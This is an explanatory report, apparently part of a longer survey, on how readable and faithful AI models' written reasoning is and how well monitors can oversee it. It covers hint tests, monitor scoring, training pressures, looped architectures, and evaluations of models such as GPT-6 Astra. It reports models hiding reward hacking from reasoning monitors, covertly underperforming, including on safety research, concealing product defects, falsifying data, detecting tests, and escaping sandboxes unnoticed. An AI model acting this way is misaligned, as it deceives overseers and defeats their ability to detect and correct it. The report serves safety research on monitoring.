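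Researchers can also reveal the reasoning to the model one passage at a time and see whether any passage changes its likely answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond. In about 42% of the reasoning texts, at least one passage shifted the probability of the eventual answer by more than ten percentage points. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on Scruples, a set of ethical dilemmas, the figure was 15%. The other texts may still have influenced the answer, since many small shifts could add up.

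A model can need its written reasoning even if that text misleads a reader. Davies and Bearman describe a model that needs the extra passes writing gives it, but uses them for a calculation that the words don't reflect. Erasing the text would then lower accuracy, as it did in the experiments by He and colleagues, even though an overseer would learn little from reading it. An experiment of that kind can therefore show that a model needs its text without showing that the text is true.

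### Measuring legibility

Legibility is the easiest of the three properties to measure, because a reader needs only the text. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade written reasoning from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow). They also graded coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. They considered only correct answers to hard problems, so that a low grade would reflect unclear or missing reasoning rather than a model's failure at the task.

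To check the grader, the researchers deliberately damaged good texts. Rewriting a text in a fictional language sharply lowered its legibility grade, and deleting an important step lowered its coverage grade. They then graded five models from 2025. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3-235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. The lapses included DeepSeek-R1 switching to Chinese and GPT-OSS 120B presenting solutions that did not appear in its reasoning.

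These scores are high, but a model could get them by writing a complete and valid derivation that it did not use. The researchers also warn that the method does not test models that are trying to evade a monitor, and that it might overestimate how monitorable models are outside benchmarks.

### Measuring faithfulness with hints

Faithfulness is much harder to measure, because checking it directly would require an independent account of how the model reached its answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure exists, so researchers use proxies.

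The best-known proxy is the hint test. A researcher asks a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful text should mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic brought the test to wide attention in 2025, using six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and what appeared to be the grading code. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

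Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its size did. A simple keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Similarly, when OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, a monitor learned less from the replies alone than from the reasoning behind them. On this evidence, an overseer should read a model's reasoning and not rely on what it tells the user.

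The percentages are less reliable than they look. Young found that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Zaman and Srivastava raise a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), arguing that the test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. When they applied it to three small models, it labelled at least 80% of the texts unfaithful, but other tests disagreed about many of these. One of those tests makes a model unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the texts that the researchers could examine this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

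They also sampled many texts for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, sampling more texts made little difference. So selective summary explains only some of the omissions. But a monitor usually sees only one text, and a missing consideration is a problem for it whatever the reason.

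METR objects that Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them in a single pass, without needing to write about them. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Among 21,272 runs in which a model needed written reasoning to make sense of the clue, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

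METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and asked it whether the model had used a clue. It detected clue use in 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly found none in 96.2% of those without. Even for the easiest clues, which the models often failed to mention, it detected about 99%. This is good evidence that unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. But METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. The task also made detection easier, because a model that takes the answer to a very hard problem from a clue has no real solution to show. A slight bias in an ordinary decision would be harder to notice.

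### Measuring monitorability

Researchers can measure how often a monitor gets the right answer from a text, rather than whether the text is true to the model's computation. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments for this purpose. In some, the researchers make one change, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, which human experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

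The suite scores a monitor by g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes as sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it clears. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product.

Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning from 200 runs, half of them bad. It flags 80 of the 100 bad runs and clears 95 of the 100 good ones. Its score is the product of those two rates, 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If it is given only the actions and flags 50 bad runs while still clearing 95 good ones, it scores 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good runs, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average. METR's results for the clue detector give a score of about 0.96.

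A monitor with a high score can still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms. If one run in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 runs contain 100 bad ones. The monitor that scores 0.76 would catch 80 of them but also flag 5% of the 99,900 good runs, which is 4,995. Fewer than one alert in 60 would be genuine, and someone would have to sort through the rest.

Tests that use a hint need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen the suggested answer anyway. If a model gives that answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for at least two thirds of the cases where the model gives the answer with the hint. If a monitor reports the hint's influence in half of all those cases, its detection rate is adjusted to 0.50 ÷ 0.67, or 0.75. The score caps this figure at 1 and multiplies it by the geometric mean of two specificities, which are the rates at which the monitor correctly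 reports no influence. One covers runs with the hint in which the model did not give the suggested answer, and the other covers runs without the hint.

Chance can distort this version of the score. With 30 runs of each type, a hint that has no effect will appear to have an effect about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect it. Guan and colleagues found that this had caused a false decline in one of their results, on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. OpenAI has published most of the suite's data, and another developer uses the suite with the same two-stage procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

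In almost every setting OpenAI studied, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think also improved it faster when it could read the reasoning, which is encouraging for using weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. The clearest failure was on Scruples, a test of whether the reasoning reveals a wish to please the user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI cautions that models may recognise the tests as tests, and that the results may not apply to misbehaviour in real use.

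### Necessary reasoning with important omissions

METR's findings suggested that monitoring works when a model needs its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, read patient records and chose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of naming the right condition without written reasoning, so the text could not be justifying a diagnosis it had already made.

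They then removed one item at a time from the record and compared how often the model got the diagnosis right, using at least a thousand samples for each version. If, for example, the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it does not, then sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. A second model read the reasoning and found that it almost never used these items, although it sometimes restated them.

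The model may have needed text for the hard part of the diagnosis and taken the patient's sex into account in a single pass at the end. To test this, the researchers kept the reasoning from a record without the item and added the item only when the model settled on its answer. This reproduced only 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. The items had mostly influenced the earlier reasoning, without appearing in it as reasons.

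Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable only when a behaviour takes many consecutive passes devoted mainly to it. That would explain why METR's difficult clues showed up in the text and the patient's sex did not. It would also limit the case for requiring readable reasoning, which depends on harmful behaviour having to go through text. An agent planning a break-in would probably have to devote many steps to the plan, but an agent could slightly favour its developer's products, or one group of job applicants, perhaps without devoting any steps to it.

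The experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether larger models omit as much. The researchers also point out that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by describing every item in the record as influential.

### What training does to written reasoning

When a monitor finds a model planning to cheat, it is dangerous to train the model not to have such thoughts, though that is the obvious response. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of a 2025 result by Baker and colleagues, training directly against a monitor can teach a model to keep the bad behaviour and make it less legible.

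Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the most reward, so penalizing a model for writing that it intends to cheat can teach it to cheat without saying so. Suppose that cheating on a difficult task earns 1 point, honest attempts earn 0.2 on average because they usually fail, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever a monitor finds an intention to cheat in the text. Cheating openly then earns 0.5, which is still more than honest work earns. The model can avoid the penalty and earn the full point by changing only what it writes, so if it ever happens to cheat without mentioning it, training will tend to reinforce that habit.

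A law that penalised developers for incriminating text in a model's reasoning would give them the same incentive to train the model to stop writing it, without correcting the behaviour behind it. A sensible rule would treat such text as a reason to investigate.

Leaving the reasoning text alone is not always enough to keep it monitorable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models on tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions, without ever rewarding or penalising the reasoning. In one task, the model was told to stay within a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it had to compare two equally good responses and earned more for preferring the one by Google's Gemini. In a programming task, it earned a reward only if its program passed some of the tests and failed others. For comparison,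 they trained a second set of models with rewards that matched the instructions.

The models with faulty rewards cheated in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating, and the average g-mean² was 0.13. Some answers were three times the word limit, while the reasoning was mainly about how to stay within it. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped on two of the tasks but not on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

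These results fit poorly with the usual explanation for why models write incriminating plans, which is that training on final answers puts no direct pressure on the text. The models in this study were under no such pressure either, but they learned to do one thing while writing about another. OpenAI, by contrast, saw no meaningful loss of monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, and an improvement early on. The results may differ because Yan and Hewitt trained only on the faulty reward and chose tasks where cheating takes little thought. Developers cannot avoid faulty rewards entirely, though, because no one can check every complex task perfectly.

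Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They gave a language model example answers with the rewards they had earned and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They then repeated the training, including this guess in half of the attempts, so that the models learned to state the real aim even when the guess was absent. The monitor caught 85% of the cheating, and the average g-mean² rose to 0.37. The models still cheated 79% of the time, so the method mainly made them more open about it. The method also led to more false alarms about properly trained models, especially on the comparison task.

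Anwar and colleagues tried to train monitorability directly, without telling the model what a monitor looks for. For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and answer. A piece of reasoning earns a higher reward if it makes its own answer more likely than the other pieces of reasoning would, so it has to carry information about what the model will do. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A further constraint discourages the model from changing what a given piece of reasoning leads it to do, which makes a private code harder to develop.

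The researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative:

- **Training for short reasoning.** GPT-OSS-120B had lost some monitorability on GPQA-Diamond after training to write less. The method recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length.
- **Training against a monitor.** A small Qwen model cheated on 86% of programming tasks, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards it cheated on 27%, and the monitor caught 37%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest runs. By the simple formula, its g-mean² rose from about 0.01 to 0.36.
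- **Training on documents about concealment.** A customer-service model had learned to hide product defects from customers. It denied a defect in 56% of relevant cases before the treatment and 25% after it, and the share of these denials that a monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%.

Longer texts did not explain the improvement in the Qwen model. When the researchers rewarded only length, the texts were about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Much of the benefit came from the models misbehaving less rather than being more open about misbehaviour. The repairs were partial, and a monitor still missed most of the Qwen model's remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion.

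Training can therefore improve or worsen written reasoning, depending on what it rewards. A regulator that sees only a finished model's text would find it hard to tell which has happened, so it would also need to know how the developer trained the model.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, combine these properties into a chain of five conditions. A model must produce written reasoning and need it for complex tasks. That reasoning must be in readable human language, and it must be faithful. A monitor must be able to use it to catch harmful behaviour, and must do better than it would by watching actions alone. If several conditions fail at once, the earliest in the chain is where monitoring first broke down.

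They considered 21 things that developers could disclose and chose an indicator for each condition. They then used system cards (the reports companies publish with new models) and other research published up to mid-October 2026 to check what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose.

| Condition | What developers should disclose | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
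| Written reasoning exists and complex tasks require it | Access for qualified outsiders to the full text and relevant details of the model's architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| The text is in readable language | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| The text is faithful | Results from several tests of faithfulness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial | Partial | Partial |
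| Reading the text adds to watching actions | Difference in performance with and without the text | Full | Full | Full |

The indicator for the fourth condition is the share of harmful runs the monitor misses, which is 20% in the earlier example. The gain for the fifth is 0.76 − 0.475 = 0.285. Faithfulness needs several tests because a text can be unfaithful in different ways. Hints can expose a justification written after the fact. Altering or removing parts of the text can show whether the model depends on its content. If performance drops when the text is reworded without changing its meaning, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

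The faithfulness condition is stricter than monitoring requires. In Guan and colleagues' multiplication example and METR's clue experiments, a monitor succeeded even though the written reasoning was incomplete. But Bürger and colleagues' experiment shows that written reasoning can omit an important influence and still look sound. The condition is more convincing if it covers only considerations that matter for safety, although developers would have to decide in advance which ones those are.

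The audit measures disclosure, so a company could get a full score by reporting very poor results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The companies use different tests and definitions, so their results are hard to compare.

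Most published figures come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without the full reasoning texts. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, developers did give METR their models' unedited chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may share such texts, and Anthropic has said it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture if they are highly relevant to a risk assessment. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation.

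## Why stronger models rely less on written reasoning

An overseer learns most from reading a model's text when the model cannot do the task without writing. The leading models of late 2026 can do much more without writing than those from earlier in the year, and they have more control over what they write. Better pretraining is one cause. Some architectures also let a model repeat layers before it writes anything, and later training can change the language of the reasoning and the model's control over it.

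Researchers track this change with two measures. No-CoT capability is how difficult a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning. A monitor may have nothing to read when this capability is high. CoT controllability is how far a model can shape the contents of its written reasoning when instructed to. A model with high controllability may leave out the reasoning a monitor needs to see. A high score on either measure is not a sign of bad intentions.

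### Better pretraining

Developers judge pretraining partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens.

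Models with lower perplexity tend to have higher no-CoT capability. A plausible reason is that people often write down results without the working. An answer key, for example, may give only the answer to a sum, such as 6. Unless a model has memorised the answer, it can predict the 6 with confidence only by doing the sum in one forward pass. Pretraining on many such passages rewards a model for fitting more useful computation into each pass.

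In November 2026 Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and AI-written training text affect the two measures. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and AI-written training text could increase CoT controllability. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale up to more intelligent systems.

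The study describes the two measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its steps, and a model that can reason in unusual ways when instructed may never do so unprompted. The measures therefore show how far monitorability could decline, and the actual decline may be smaller. The conclusion is still striking because it concerns the method that Pachocki, who co-wrote the study, has called OpenAI's primary bet.

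draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently go with greater no-CoT ability. The post calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship between the two for their own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation of this kind cannot show whether better prediction itself makes the difference or something that usually accompanies it, such as a larger model. For monitoring it hardly matters, since developers are pursuing all of these improvements.

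UK AISI measures no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need to solve competition mathematics problems that the model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's result as 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. The institute's December report put Astra's horizon higher, at about 40 minutes.

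A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and roughly estimated the horizon at eight minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Astra came out in September 2026. Using data up to April of that year, the same researchers had forecast that horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

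### Architectures that repeat layers

In an ordinary transformer, activations go through each layer once and the model then produces a token. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, they go through some of the layers several times first:

1. The first layers process the input and pass their activations to a block of middle layers.
2. The middle layers process the activations in order.
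3. The result returns to the start of the block, and the same layers process it again using the same weights.
4. After a number of rounds, the result goes on to the last layers, and the model produces one token.

Within a single pass, an early layer can therefore use the result of a later one, which it receives in the next round.

Suppose a model has six layers and each performs one step of a calculation. An ordinary model gets six sequential steps per token. A looped model that runs the middle four layers for four rounds gets 1 + (4 × 4) + 1 = 18 steps, and with ten rounds it gets 1 + (4 × 10) + 1 = 42. Suppose also that each model must do a calculation with 36 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and that a single token can hold any intermediate result.

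| | Ordinary model | Looped, four rounds | Looped, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with their own weights | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sequential steps per token | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Tokens needed for 36 steps | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Intermediate results in the text | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Real layers can do more than one elementary operation, and real intermediate results often take several tokens to write. Still, the last row shows why looping worries people who rely on reading a model's reasoning. All three models do the same calculation, but the ordinary one writes out five intermediate results and the third writes none. Each round of the loop instead passes a list of numbers to the next, and those numbers never appear in the text that a monitor checks.

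Looping still leaves a limit on how much a model can reason without writing, as long as the designers cap the number of rounds. Experimental designs that feed activations back in place of tokens might not have such a cap.

Public knowledge of looping in Astra comes from the press. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the model's architecture, and that some safety experts feared this would make people lose the ability to monitor agents' reasoning sooner. According to Fortune, the method can considerably reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, and many businesses are complaining about the cost of using AI. The monitorability chapter of OpenAI's system card mentions "architectural changes" only in passing and doesn't describe any.

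If the reports of looping are right, it is hard to tell how much looping contributed. The analysts who estimated Astra's time horizon found that it performed much better on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as looking up one item to find the next, where extra sequential steps should help most. But if the chief scientist's comparison with GPT-4 counts repeated layers, Astra has at most about twice as many sequential steps as GPT-4, which seems too few to explain a ninefold increase over Astra's immediate predecessor. Better use of each step probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

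### Changes in the language of the reasoning

Even when a model needs its written reasoning, training that rewards only the final answer can let the text become hard for people to read, partly because shorter notes take less compute to produce.

UK AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally still understand it, but unclear phrases have become more frequent. The institute expects that a reader with the right context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, would understand some of these phrases but not others. It tested single exchanges, and has preliminary evidence that the text becomes less legible later in a long task. That would be unfortunate, because monitors most need legible text during long tasks.

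Wording can also become vaguer while staying readable. On coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly, OpenAI found that Astra often described tricks for earning the reward as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more plainly described them as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but does not regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

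Developers can also apply training pressure to written reasoning by mistake. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading written reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had done so. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The episode suggests that a small amount of accidental grading does limited damage, but it also shows that OpenAI did not always know whether it was following its own policy.

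### Control over what the text contains

In March 2026, models' ability to control their written reasoning, called controllability, looked reassuringly low. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* described tests in which models had to solve a problem while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse after more reinforcement learning, when they reasoned for longer, and when the problems were harder. Telling them about a monitor raised their scores only slightly, and incentives to avoid the monitor did not remove the limitation. The researchers concluded that controllability was unlikely to undermine monitoring for the time being, but acknowledged that nobody understood well why it was so low. OpenAI described models' reasoning at the time as generally interpretable and easy to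 monitor.

Six months later, OpenAI ran the same tests on Astra. Instructions are harder to follow over a long text, so the company compared texts of similar length. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one example, the models had to alternate upper- and lower-case letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 debated whether to follow the instruction for much of its text, then didn't follow it. Astra followed it from the first word, and its working was shorter and still correct.

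UK AISI's own test had similar results, with Astra following the constraint in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. But according to 凤凰网科技, the institute's December report found that recent models still struggle to keep content out of their reasoning when the text runs to tens of thousands of words. The finding also applies only to models given an explicit instruction, and the report has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

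The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability appears to have reversed. In the March study, more reinforcement learning went with lower controllability, but Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning took place, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the difference. It found that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability. This makes intuitive sense, because a model that depends less on written reasoning to do a task has more freedom in what it writes. If that explanation is right, better pretraining could weaken monitoring both by reducing models' need to write out their reasoning and by giving them more control over what they do write.

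OpenAI's statement about architecture is about controllability and doesn't address whether architectural changes increased Astra's no-CoT capability. Wang and colleagues later found that some architectural changes do increase no-CoT capability.

### What monitors could and could not see in Astra

*Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's release-day summary, lists the decline in monitorability among the most important safety facts about Astra. According to the system card, OpenAI first ran its standard suite of tests, scored by g-mean², without encouraging Astra to hide anything. A monitor that read only the written reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of text. So did a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's monitors do in practice.

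Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter texts, which were more often empty or nearly empty and more likely to omit the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests, but on two it did not. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the text misleadingly gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion, so more text would not have helped a monitor.

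A monitor given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Some of that is real progress, since Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But OpenAI attributes one of the higher scores to Astra being worse at hiding a violation, and found that Astra's intent to hide it had not decreased.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra could avoid detection if it tried. When researchers merely told it that a monitor would read its reasoning, it wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer violations. A monitor that could also see its actions still caught every violation in that test. Underperformance was harder to detect, because a deliberately poor answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being noticed. The reasoning monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate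 errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried this of its own accord, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

In November 2026 OpenAI reported covert underperformance in AI safety research. The written reasoning mostly showed no decision to underperform. This is worrying because developers increasingly use models to help with safety research, and mediocre work could delay the methods they need to oversee later models without any single action looking like sabotage.

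The strongest evidence for monitoring comes from harder tasks. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and asked it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. So the premise that a model must write out its reasoning on hard tasks still held for Astra, although fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

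UK AISI's assessment is consistent with these results but narrower. It found capabilities that could help Astra evade monitoring but did not directly test whether Astra succeeds. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the reasoning, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version of Astra, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

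### How often models suspect a test

Suspicion of being tested, which affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in 2025, has become much more common. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found in its own testing that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

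Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed suspicion of a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting was 27.7%. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it so often suspected a test and the time for testing was short.

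Models are less likely to suspect they are being tested when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and let the new models take the next turn. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Astra took about half as many seriously objectionable actions as Sol, and it still took fewer when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had voiced suspicion.

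These figures include only suspicion that a model writes down. If models write down less of their reasoning, the rate could fall while the suspicion stays the same, and a developer might mistake the drop for progress. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning may not remain visible in the text.

### What the experts expected and what UK AISI then measured

UK AISI had warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to weaken. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and colleagues, drew on their 25 interviews, a literature review and their own analysis. They described more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, and called a way "likely" if they gave it a 55 to 75% chance. Some have little to do with chain of thought. For example, future systems might store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep changing their weights between uses, so the model an investigator examines would no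 longer be the one that caused the incident.

The experts agreed more about the direction than about the remedies. UK AISI records several disagreements:

- **Latent reasoning.** Some doubted that architectures which reason entirely in activations will replace those that reason in text. If they do, overseers lose one of their best sources of evidence.
- **Actions.** The experts differed on whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, developers need stronger evidence before deployment that a model is aligned.
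- **Staged temptations.** They also disagreed about whether a model's behaviour in scenarios designed to tempt it says much about its behaviour elsewhere.
- **Training for oversight.** Developers can train models to be honest or to make their reasoning more transparent, but the habit might not carry over from training to real use.

In a personal note introducing the report, lead author Taylor called current oversight "not great, not terrible", since people can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things. But Taylor worried that today's conditions may be unusually easy.

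Seven months later, the institute had measurements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The evidence comes from the institute's own pre-release tests of leading models, so it does not depend on developers' accounts of their models.

In a test that bears directly on the disagreement about actions, the institute asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a second recent model, whose developer the institute did not name.

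The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is likely to break out in ordinary use. But it does count against monitoring only actions when written reasoning becomes less informative, because both kinds of monitoring may weaken as models improve.

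The 96% figure similarly strengthens the doubts about staged temptations. The experts' disagreement about latent reasoning is harder for outsiders to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published perplexity scores for their pretrained models, and draganover notes that both are discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought. There is less public evidence about Google DeepMind. Davies and Bearman's audit found that the company had made only partial disclosures on four of the audit's five conditions, including whether complex tasks still require written reasoning.

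### Whether developers can reverse the decline

Developers choose their models' architectures, data and rewards, so they could in principle choose differently if they disliked the results. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how such choices affect monitorability. How much different choices would help depends on what is causing models to rely less on written reasoning.

Architecture is the easiest cause to reverse. A company can build its next model without loops, though it would lose the savings in computing power. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else equal. But if OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause Astra's increased controllability, removing any loops would not fix that part of the problem. A company would also have to decide before an expensive training run, because it cannot simply remove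 loops from a finished model.

The style of the reasoning and the model's control over it come largely from later training, so later training might repair them. Anwar and colleagues partly restored monitorability in models that had lost it. They also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that nobody had deliberately damaged, and made those models' written reasoning influence their answers more. The models were far less capable than Astra, and nobody has published a comparable repair of a leading model. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in controllability in future training runs.

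A developer could also make a model write more. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and Astra's deficit shrank considerably at greater lengths. But increasing the reasoning from 500 to 2,000 tokens takes about four times as many passes through the model, and users have to wait and pay for them. Length alone is also a poor target, because a model that doesn't need the extra text may fill it with irrelevant steps.

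The reply is weakest for pretraining. Better prediction makes models more useful at almost everything, but it also raises their no-CoT capability, and no one has shown how to keep the usefulness without the silent reasoning. A company could stop raising no-CoT capability at some level and fall behind its competitors, or it could use a weaker model that has to write out its work for the riskiest tasks. The second option is a smaller sacrifice and is possible now, but it gives the most sensitive work to a less capable system and stops being useful when the task is beyond that system.

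A company can at least keep users from turning off a model's written reasoning. OpenAI, for example, has no plans to offer a setting in which Astra answers without it. But Astra sometimes wrote no reasoning even when it was free to do so.
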